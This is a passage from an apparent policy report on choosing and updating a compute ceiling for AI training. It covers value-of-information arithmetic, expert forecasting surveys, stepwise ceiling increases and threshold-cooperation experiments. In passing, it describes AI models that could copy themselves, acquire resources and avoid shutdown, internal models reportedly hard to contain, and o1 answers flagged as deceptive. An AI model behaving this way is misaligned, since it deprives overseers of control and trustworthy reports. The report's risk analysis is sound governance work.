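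Some of the best evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing measurements of progress might therefore speed up the progress that a regime is meant to slow. Davidson still wants companies to publish more of their data. Under an agreement, they could instead give the data to inspectors in confidence.

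Outsiders who see only released models may also miss an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that this reading no longer holds once Anthropic's internal models are included.

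Experiments would avoid many of the problems of working from released models. Ho suggests repeating Gundlach and colleagues' tests with more compute and studying how a compute shortage affects progress. MIRI's draft would give inspectors the code and data for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could train models with last year's methods and this year's and compare the results. The choice of baseline matters, because Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Inspectors would also need runs of several sizes, up to the ceiling, to see whether the gains grow with scale. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the smallest runs, at 10^22 FLOP, would cost around $10,000 each.

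## Which evidence would move the estimate most

Uplift trials, capability tests and measurements of algorithmic progress all provide evidence about danger-onset compute, but a regime with a limited research budget has to decide which to fund first. Research agendas such as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) list questions whose answers could help reduce catastrophic risks. A regime could rank such questions by splitting its uncertainty into parts and calculating what it would gain by removing each one, or by asking well-informed people what would change their minds.

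### Splitting the width

Suppose a regime is setting a ceiling that will apply in a year's time, and its estimate of danger-onset compute at that date has a width of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The variance is 1.5², or 2.25. The regime traces it to three questions (the split, like the other worked numbers here, is invented):

- How capable does a model have to be before it is dangerous? (variance 1.00)
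- How much compute does it take to reach that level with today's methods? (0.64)
- How far will a year of algorithmic progress lower that amount? (0.61, the square of the 0.78 orders of magnitude derived earlier from Scher's forecast)

All three variances are on the scale of compute. A variance of 1.00 for the first question means that uncertainty about which level of capability is dangerous makes the compute needed uncertain by a factor of about ten either way.

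If the three errors are independent, their variances add up, and a complete answer to one question removes the variance of the corresponding error from the total. The earlier payoff formula then gives the value of each answer, where one unit is the benefit of a tenfold rise in the ceiling and crossing the danger point loses 100 units.

| Questions answered | Remaining width | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|
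| Dangerous level of capability | 1.12 | 1.0 |
| Compute needed today | 1.27 | 0.6 |
| A year of algorithmic progress | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| Compute and progress | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| Capability and progress | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Capability and compute | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| All three | 0 | 4.4 |

The values of answering each question alone add up to 2.2 units, half the value of answering all three. Value depends on how much the width shrinks, and answering the first question removes 44% of the variance but only 25% of the width, because the other two uncertainties remain. Whichever question the regime answers last is worth between 2.4 and 3.0 units, more than the other two combined.

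A research programme that concentrates on one question will look disappointing even if it succeeds. Halving the standard deviation of each of the three errors would gain a regime 2.0 units, twice as much as answering the largest question perfectly and ignoring the others.

The errors may be correlated. If AI turns out to be very good at AI research, for example, dangerous capabilities may need less compute than expected and algorithms may improve faster. The total width would then be greater than the three parts suggest, but evidence about one question would also help answer the other.

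### What each kind of study can answer

Uplift trials address the first question, at least for misuse, because they show what people can do with a model of a given ability. The closest evidence on the danger of AI escaping human control comes from tests of whether models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But nobody knows how good a model would have to be at these things to defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

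Answering the second question requires capability tests on models of several sizes, and forecasts from smaller models to larger ones. Interpretability can help by showing which clean results to distrust. To answer the third, researchers can train models with last year's methods and this year's and compare them, or examine companies' internal records.

The questions depend on each other. Capability tests can show how scores rise with compute, but regulators can't use this to set a ceiling until they know which score corresponds to real danger. A trial without capability tests shows whether certain models are dangerous, but not how the danger changes with compute.

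Research can also reduce some uncertainties more than others. If a good uplift trial removed a fifth of the variance in the first question, it would be worth 0.2 units. Even a fifth seems generous, since the danger might take several forms. Measurements of algorithmic progress would be worth 0.5 units if they cut the uncertainty about the yearly rate from 0.78 to 0.3 orders of magnitude. Research on algorithmic progress would then deserve funding first, although a perfect answer there is worth less than a perfect answer to the first question. The experiments may also be cheaper, since the smallest comparison runs would cost far less than the Active Site trial.

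### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends on the assumed split, and also on how long the ceiling has to last.

| Assumption | Variances (capability, compute, progress) | Value of answering each alone | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 1.00, 0.64, 0.61 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Little agreement about what is dangerous | 1.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Ceiling set two years ahead | 1.00, 0.64, 2.44 | 0.7, 0.4, 1.9 | 5.7 |
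| Effective limits on AI research | 1.00, 0.64, 0.04 | 1.3, 0.7, 0.0 | 3.8 |

If algorithmic progress runs at a steady but unknown yearly rate, the error in forecasting it is twice as large after two years as after one, and the variance of that error is four times as large. A regime that expects to keep the same ceiling for two years should therefore measure algorithmic progress first. A regime that has slowed research, and is confident that the limits work, gains almost nothing from measuring the rate and should study the dangers themselves.

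The split also assumes bell curves, so it understates the value of evidence about a danger point that is unlikely but very low. In the earlier example, the regime gave a rival estimate near 10^23 FLOP a weight of only 5%, yet disagreement between that estimate and the main one accounts for 0.76 of the total variance of 1.34. A study that settled which estimate was right would be worth 3.2 units, because the rival estimate keeps the ceiling near 10^22 FLOP and the study has a 95% chance of ruling it out. If the regime treated everything as one bell curve, it would value the same study at only 1.1 units. A regime should therefore look for the reason its ceiling is low before it looks for its largest uncertainty.

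### Asking what would change people's minds

These variances are all assumptions, and no published study seems to have estimated them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey about the Active Site trial, has tried a more direct method: asking people which future events would change their view of AI risk.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged these at about one a minute, and a selection went into a longer survey with about 20 minutes for each question. Eleven experts also took part in the longer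 survey, but each answered only some questions, so every question had four to six expert answers.

The study measures information by how much of a person's uncertainty a question would remove. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. Suppose someone puts extinction at p, gives a question a chance q of resolving "yes", and would then change their estimate to p₁ after a "yes" or p₀ after a "no". The question's score is

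share of uncertainty removed = 1 − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

A question can get a low score even if its answer would change someone's mind a lot. Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely, and expects the answer to move them to either 15% or 5% with equal probability, would give the question a score of only 4.5%.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an ineffective global response? | 6.34% | not asked |
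| Will AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Will developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power? | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Will there still be no highly capable AI that experts consider aligned by 2070? | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Will the United States legally limit the compute available to anyone before 2050? | 0.13% | not asked |

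The last question was a popular one from a forecasting website. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular ones from such sites.

The exact ranking deserves little trust. Almost nine-tenths of the average score of 3.55% came from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The top score of 6.34% also depended on a single strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. They also found a correlation of 0.03 between the superforecasters' quick scores for the 2030 questions and the same people's considered scores two months later. Everyone gave no value to a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, in the quick round, but it came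 second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey.

For the experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. If the experts are right, much of the best evidence will arrive decades after governments have to choose a ceiling. The superforecasters showed no clear difference between the two periods.

### The question that best narrowed the gap

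In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for evidence that would bring opposing camps closer together. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, argued and proposed questions that might explain their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

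One of the strongest questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

| METR question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
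| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The finding would make the typical sceptic ten times as worried, but sceptics thought it very unlikely. It would hardly change the concerned group's level of worry, presumably because they expected AI to acquire these abilities sooner or later. Several more years without such a finding would somewhat reassure them.

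An expected reduction of 5% is small partly because the two camps were so far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary that people would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to settle most of their disagreement. The project also didn't ask how people would react to several results at once. If the questions complement each other as the three sources in the variance split do, scores for single questions would understate what a broad research programme could achieve.

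The results of testing mattered more than whether testing happened. A question about whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems had no value for the median member of either group.

### How the questions look in late 2026

METR's question of whether AI models can survive on their own and resist being shut down is still open. In its October 2026 review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities, so it probably had not found that they could do both. The newer internal models that Mills described as hard to contain come closer, but the evidence about them comes from anonymous accounts, not an evaluator, and a model can be hard to contain without being able to support itself outside.

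Those accounts still change what the question is worth. For a sceptic whose estimates match the medians in the table, with a 1% chance of the finding, the METR question removes about 1.6% of their uncertainty. If the sceptic now thinks the finding is 30% likely, and would react to it in the same way, the question removes 8.5%. A test is worth more when its result is hard to predict, so scores from 2023 may greatly understate how much sceptics could learn from evaluators today.

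Another conditional-trees question shows how hard it is to predict one's own reaction to evidence. It asked about deceptive AI by 2030, and would resolve "yes" if a leading company reported that one of its most advanced models had behaved deceptively. OpenAI arguably did so in 2024, when it disclosed that monitoring had flagged a small share of its o1 models' answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had given the question a 32% chance of resolving "yes" and expected, on average, to become about three times as worried if it did. They probably had something more alarming in mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as predicted.

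Participants in the adversarial project also estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant said 10%. AI has since solved several famous open problems, which is surprising given those forecasts, but the median sceptic had said that such an event would not change their estimate of catastrophe at all.

### Why these scores can't set a research budget

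Both surveys ask about human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and evidence can change that estimate in one direction while changing the best ceiling in the other. The median concerned participant put catastrophe at 17% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly accidents, compared with about 23% if it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was mostly because such accidents could push AI leaders, policymakers and the public to take the risk more seriously. Yet the same accidents would be evidence that danger begins at lower compute, which is a reason to lower the ceiling. (Another version of the question moved the group the other way, to 37%, so the wording matters too.)

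The low score for limits on compute measures only how much superforecasters would learn about extinction from the news that the United States had adopted a limit. Rosenberg and colleagues note that new AI regulations might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to need them. These effects could cancel out in a forecast even if the regulations worked well. The question also covered any legal limit on anyone's hardware, so the score is almost no evidence about a treaty ceiling or the value of setting one accurately.

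Algorithmic progress is the clearest example of a subject that can barely reduce people's uncertainty and still be valuable to study when setting a ceiling. In the adversarial project, a question about fast gains in AI efficiency reduced the median concerned participant's uncertainty by 0.06% and did not reduce the median sceptic's. Yet the same subject can be the most valuable one to study for a regime that has to keep a ceiling up to date, as it was when the ceiling had to last two years.

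In a survey designed for setting a ceiling, experts would instead state the compute at which they think danger begins, and the level below which they see only a 1% chance of it. They would then say how both figures would change after each possible result of a proposed study. Analysts could put the answers into the payoff formula and compare the study's value with its cost. The answers would still be rough, because people find conditional forecasts hard. McCaslin and colleagues often had to ask participants to revise answers that made two events together more likely than one of them alone. But even rough answers would provide an estimate of the lower tail, which existing surveys leave out and on which a cautious ceiling mainly depends.

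## Learning by raising the ceiling in steps

Researchers can learn a good deal about danger-onset compute from existing models, but some evidence, such as whether a trend in test scores continues at higher compute, will appear only if someone trains a larger one. A regime could therefore raise its ceiling a little, watch what happens, and raise it again if nothing goes wrong. Whether this is safer than one large increase depends on what the regime learns from each step beyond the fact that no catastrophe followed.

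### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out how the chance of learning more should affect an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The forest can't be restored once the road is built, so waiting lets planners learn more while they can still choose either option.

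Suppose raising a ceiling is irreversible because people will download the new models. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented.) Raising it brings an immediate benefit of 2, and later either a further benefit of 10, with a probability of 80%, or a loss of 30. The later result averages 8 − 6 = 2, so raising the ceiling now is worth 4. If the regime waits, it gives up the immediate 2. But if it learns in the meantime which case is true, it will raise the ceiling only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

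A regime that ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at 2. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value, which equals the expected loss that the regime avoids, 0.2 × 30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that this value is never negative, but that waiting can still be the wrong choice. In the example, the regime should raise the ceiling immediately if the first benefits are worth more than 6. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance.

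All this assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with development. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the argument for some development is stronger when only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil offshore. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing any of it, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are like the forest example. Even when development is the only source of information, a small amount of development may be enough.

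A regime with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is in a similar position to the biologists, because it can study dozens of existing models trained with more compute. Those models were trained with older methods, however, so it can't learn from them what the latest methods would produce with that much compute. Beyond the largest existing run, the regime has no models to study and is in the position of the oil company.

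### The risk of the next step

A ceiling that has proved safe rules out danger below it. Suppose the regime started with a central estimate of 10^27 and a width of 1.5, and its ceiling has proved safe at 10^24. (To keep the example simple, it has no reliable tests of larger models.) If F(c) is the probability it originally gave to danger beginning below a ceiling of 10^c, the risk of moving from a to b is

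risk of the step = [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

The denominator is the chance that 10^a was safe. For the step from 10^24 to 10^24.5, the formula gives (0.0478 − 0.0228) / 0.9772, or 2.6%.

| Step | Risk if everything below has proved safe | Total risk since 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^24.5 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10^24.5 to 10^25 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
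| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 15.6% | 35.5% |
| 10^26.5 to 10^27 | 20.7% | 48.8% |

Each success shows that the steps already taken were safe, but the next step is more dangerous than the last. Suppose, for example, that a mine is equally likely to be under any of ten paving stones. The first stone carries a one in ten risk, but if the first nine turn out to be safe, the mine must be under the tenth. With the bell curve, the risk rises even faster, because each step also moves towards the values the regime considered most likely.

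The earlier payoffs were a gain of 1 unit for a tenfold rise in the ceiling and a loss of 100 units for crossing the danger point. With these payoffs, the first half-step gains 0.5 units but has an expected loss of 2.6. It would be worth taking only if the loss from crossing the danger point were less than about 20 units.

Leaving the ceiling alone doesn't avoid the problem if algorithms keep improving. If the required compute falls threefold a year, keeping the ceiling at 10^24 for a year has almost the same effect as raising it by the first step.

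Success does make the next step safer if most of the immediate risk comes from a separate, low estimate. In the earlier example, which gave 5% weight to a rival estimate near 10^23, the risk of a half-step peaks at about 1.0% around 10^23. It falls to 0.5% for the step from 10^24 to 10^24.5, because by then the successful steps have largely ruled out the rival estimate. The risk soon rises again as the ceiling approaches the main estimate, reaching 2.0% for the step from 10^25 to 10^25.5.

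### Why small steps may gain nothing

Raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25.5 carries a 13.9% risk whether the regime does it in three steps or one. If the regime can learn only whether a step caused a catastrophe, it never gets to act on bad news. It makes its second decision only if the first step was safe, and it could have planned for that case from the start. Small steps then delay the benefits without changing the final risk.

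*Learning with Abandonment* (2018) proves a version of this for an online platform that doesn't know how much a user will put up with before leaving for good. If the user's threshold is fixed, the platform should choose one level at the start and keep to it. Keeping to one level can also be best if the threshold is redrawn each round, because the platform then learns nothing about the next round from the user staying through this one.

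Climate economists have studied a less final kind of threshold. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who knows that warming could cause an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate, but not at what temperature. Each period of warming without such a change shows that the threshold is higher than the temperature reached so far. Even with this learning, the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax, by more as time goes on, and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C, so there is still a case for stopping short. The policymaker in the model can keep making policy after the climate has tipped, whereas a regime that crosses the danger point for superintelligence may have no more decisions to make.

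Raising the ceiling in steps becomes useful when the steps give warning of danger. Suppose milder abilities appear half an order of magnitude before the dangerous one, and inspectors' tests detect them 80% of the time with no false alarms. The regime tests its most capable model before each increase and stops if it finds the milder abilities. Going from 10^24 to 10^25.5 in three steps of half an order of magnitude would then carry a total risk of 2.8%, because the tests would warn of 80% of dangers. A single jump would carry a risk of 11.9%, because tests on the model at 10^24 could only warn of dangers within the first half order of magnitude.

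The size of a safe step is therefore limited by how far ahead a warning reaches. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) comes to a similar conclusion about machines that learn by trial and error. In his model, the learner can abstain and get nothing, or act and gain at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. His algorithm explores only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, essentially in cases close to those it has already learned. If every case is far from those, it cannot explore safely. A compute regime has no such guarantee, because nobody knows that a model slightly larger than a safe one will be only slightly more dangerous.

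### Steps that only seemed safe

The table's figures hold only if the regime would know at once that it had crossed the danger point. But some harms would take time to appear. If a dangerous model caused its catastrophe after 20 years on average, with the same chance each year, a year without a catastrophe after the first half-step would lower the estimated risk only from 2.6% to 2.4%. Halving the estimate would take about 14 such years. A regime that raised its ceiling every year would have taken many more steps by then, with little evidence that the first had been safe.

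Weak tests cause the same problem. Tankov (2025) models a climate policymaker who doesn't know how much carbon the world can emit before a tipping point and can detect the crossing only through noisy measurements. The best policy alternates between strong and weak emission cuts, depending on the estimated probability that the world has crossed the tipping point. A regulator might likewise have reason to tighten and relax a compute ceiling as test results come in. However, tightening it again would not remove the models trained while it was loose.

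A model can also become more dangerous after the regime has judged it safe, as people train it further or give it better tools. Suppose such improvements have the same effect as half an order of magnitude more training compute, and the safety record at 10^24 covers only unimproved models. Raising the ceiling to 10^24.5 is then in effect raising it to 10^25, and the risk is 7.0% instead of 2.6%. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models partly for this reason. Scher and colleagues write that governments can't feasibly stop people using models that anyone can download, but could still prevent large modifications to them.

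### How fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

Economists disagree about whether a society that is still learning about AI's harms should adopt it more slowly or more quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will prove to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. If μ is the probability that there will be one and λ is its yearly rate of arrival, μ falls at the rate

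λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the main example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best plan adopts the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

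Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes the best adoption plan slower. High growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion to their assumption that society learns about harms over time, however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". He considers what happens if regulators instead learn about harms only by seeing the technology in use, and are more likely to notice them when it is used more.

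Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods but also causes damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, regulators should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can reverse the decision, and one period of full use would reveal any harm, they should adopt it at any chance below 39%. Between 25% and 39%, they should expect a small loss in the first period, but they can then keep AI only if it proves harmless.

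If they can't reverse the decision, use is a more expensive way to learn. With a 27% chance of harm, the best choice in the same example is to adopt AI at about 45% of full scale, then complete the adoption if no harm appears. With a 30% chance, it is not to adopt it at all. Gans compares the best initial pace with what it would be if regulators had no prospect of learning:

| How regulators learn | They can reverse adoption | They can't reverse adoption |
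|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if they start out optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| From research or the passage of time | No change | Slower if they start out optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Optimistic" here means they would adopt AI based on their current beliefs. Gans also finds that when regulators learn from AI's use and can reverse their decision, measures that limit damage make learning less valuable because there is less harm to avoid.

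His argument works better for releasing a model than for training one. He assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial does little harm, and he is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs and misinformation. But the first model trained past the danger point could cause the whole loss, so a regime can't keep the loss small by raising its ceiling only slightly. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their treatment of damage may not suit existential risk either.

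Whether a step is reversible also depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse, the step is largely reversible as long as nobody steals the model, because inspectors can keep it in a secure facility, test it and delete it if it fails. But if the danger is that the model will escape human control, training or testing it could itself cause that. A regime could therefore reasonably learn about misuse from the larger models themselves, while insisting on evidence from smaller models about loss of control.

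### Tying increases to evidence in advance

Under MIRI's draft, the regime could already train one larger model for testing without letting anyone else train models of that size. Its technical body can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, among other uses, and these can include training runs above the ceiling under its supervision. For runs it monitors below the ceiling, it can also demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying capabilities.

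Before such a run, the regime could write down the run's size, the tests for the model, and how long inspectors will keep the model confined. It could also state which results would raise, keep or lower the ceiling. Governments that had waited years for a larger model would be tempted to explain away a bad result if they had not agreed beforehand what it would mean. Writing the rules first would also show which tests were worthless because no result could change the decision.

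The rules need a limit on the total risk as well as on each step. Allowing a 1% risk at each step would mean a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over ten steps. Under the bell curve above, if the ceiling were at 10^24 and only 1% more risk was allowed, it could rise only to about 10^24.2 without better evidence.

The draft has no rules of this kind. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. But they don't say how much evidence would justify raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^24.5.

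The draft's emergency procedure is flawed for this purpose because one government could undo a cut to the ceiling. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if inaction would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council of member governments approves it unanimously. To make caution the default, the rules could let cuts stand until all the council's members agreed to reverse them, while still requiring their agreement for every increase.

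Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regularly convening an expert panel to revise a global compute limit, which would make routine cuts less dependent on negotiation. They note that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without the full approval of Parliament. They also propose broad ability tests, which would give the panel a basis for setting the new limit. For example, if a new model reached a given score with a third of the compute needed before, the regime could cut the ceiling to a third of its current level.

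Such a rule would stop better algorithms from effectively raising a fixed ceiling, but it couldn't justify an increase, because a broad test doesn't show which score is dangerous. The test could still help set the size of a step. The regime might permit a larger run only if the new model's forecast score was no more than a fixed amount above the highest score among models it had already found safe. A step measured by ability would remain meaningful as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use.

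### Study first, or take the step?

Relying on studies that need no larger model causes delay. Suppose the half-step from 10^24 to 10^24.5 would bring its benefit of 0.5 units evenly over ten years. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, taking the half-step now would be worth 0.5 − 2.6 = −2.1 units, so the regime would do better to keep the ceiling at 10^24. Now suppose the regime could first run a study that halves the width of its estimate to 0.75.

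Averaged over all the results the study might give, the risk of the half-step stays at 2.6%, but the regime can use the result to decide whether to take the step. About 69% of the time, the new central estimate is high enough to make the step worth taking, and the average risk in those cases is about 0.05%. Otherwise, the regime keeps its old ceiling. The study would be worth 0.31 units if it took no time and 0.24 if it took two years. These figures count only the next half-step, though a good result would often justify a larger increase.

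The regime shouldn't wait if the loss from a catastrophe would be much smaller. With a loss of 5 units, taking the half-step at once would be worth 0.37, compared with 0.33 for waiting two years for the study, but few people who want a ceiling think the loss would be that small.

Waiting can cause harm besides the lost benefits. OECD economists point out that delay can have irreversible effects too, since a government that postpones action on climate change while it learns more may allow further warming. For a compute ceiling, the comparable danger is a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that someone builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A longer study extends the time during which the regime must keep such projects from succeeding.

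## Shared evidence and agreement among rival states

This report has so far assumed that a single regime weighs the evidence and sets the ceiling. A real ceiling would depend on governments that distrust each other, and any of them might gain by secretly training a larger model. Evidence about where danger begins could therefore affect whether governments keep to a ceiling, as well as where they set it.

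### Why a known threshold helps

Economists who study climate treaties have examined a similar problem. Countries would be better off if they all cut their emissions, but each saves money by leaving the cuts to others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties follow their own interest and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that a known catastrophic threshold can remove the dilemma. Suppose countries are together cutting emissions just enough to avoid crossing the threshold. A country that cut slightly less would save a little money but bring on a catastrophe that hurt it too. If the catastrophe is bad enough, no country wants to cut less, and in Barrett's words "nature herself enforces an agreement". Countries still need a treaty to reassure each other, because none would make the effort if it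 expected the rest to do nothing.

If nobody knows where the threshold is, a country that cuts slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. The saving may be worth more to it than the extra risk, so the dilemma returns. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference.

### The poker-chip experiments

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy the group up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. With a threshold of 150 chips, each student would finish with €12.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and €4 down if no one bought any. Before buying chips, the students proposed group targets and made pledges, all nonbinding.

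When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of these groups didn't know how large the loss would be, and they did no worse than the others. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, each chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying it is in the student's own interest if

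15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

They tested three more ranges centred on 150, with ten groups each, and compared them with two conditions from the first experiment.

| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips given | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
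| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 | 77 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three conditions beyond the dividing line, only one group had any chance, and it was 7%. Cooperation collapsed somewhere between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show more precisely where.

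### Warnings that arrive halfway

Governments would receive new evidence while an agreement was running. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with groups of six who contributed over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for those facing a very wide range. When a surprise warning narrowed the range by 70%, the chance was 38%. A warning that narrowed it by 90% raised the chance to 61%, but with ten groups per condition this rise was not statistically significant. Uncertainty did less harm than in the poker-chip games, perhaps because players could see whether others were keeping their pledges.

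Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested a moving threshold in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. A moving threshold is closer to the compute problem, because better algorithms bring the danger point down towards a fixed ceiling. They put 750 people into groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Each person could contribute up to four tokens in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining tokens. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was really around 150.

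| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 from the start | 64% |
| Range of 100–200 from the start | 28% |
| Range of 50–150, then 135–165 | 28% |
| Range of 50–150, then 145–155 | 36% |

The warnings made people contribute more, but the warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the range of 100–200 all along. Timing was part of the problem, because five people could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, and a group that had given fewer than 50 by then could no longer reach 150. Certainty about the threshold also helped less than in earlier experiments, probably because reaching 150 took three-quarters of the group's tokens.

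Proposals and pledges from the second half predicted how much groups gave, but those from the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that countries make new commitments when a warning arrives. Governments in a compute agreement could likewise do this whenever new evidence lowered the ceiling.

### A dividing line for compute

For a single regime, the value of a study was nearly proportional to the reduction in width. Between rivals, it can come almost all at once. Suppose two states think danger-onset compute is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R orders of magnitude wide, and they agree on a ceiling at the bottom of that range. (The numbers in this and the other compute examples are invented.) Each order of magnitude of cheating is worth 40 units to a state, mainly because it gets ahead of its rival, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. Keeping to the ceiling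 is in a state's own interest if

100/R ≥ 40, or R ≤ 2.5

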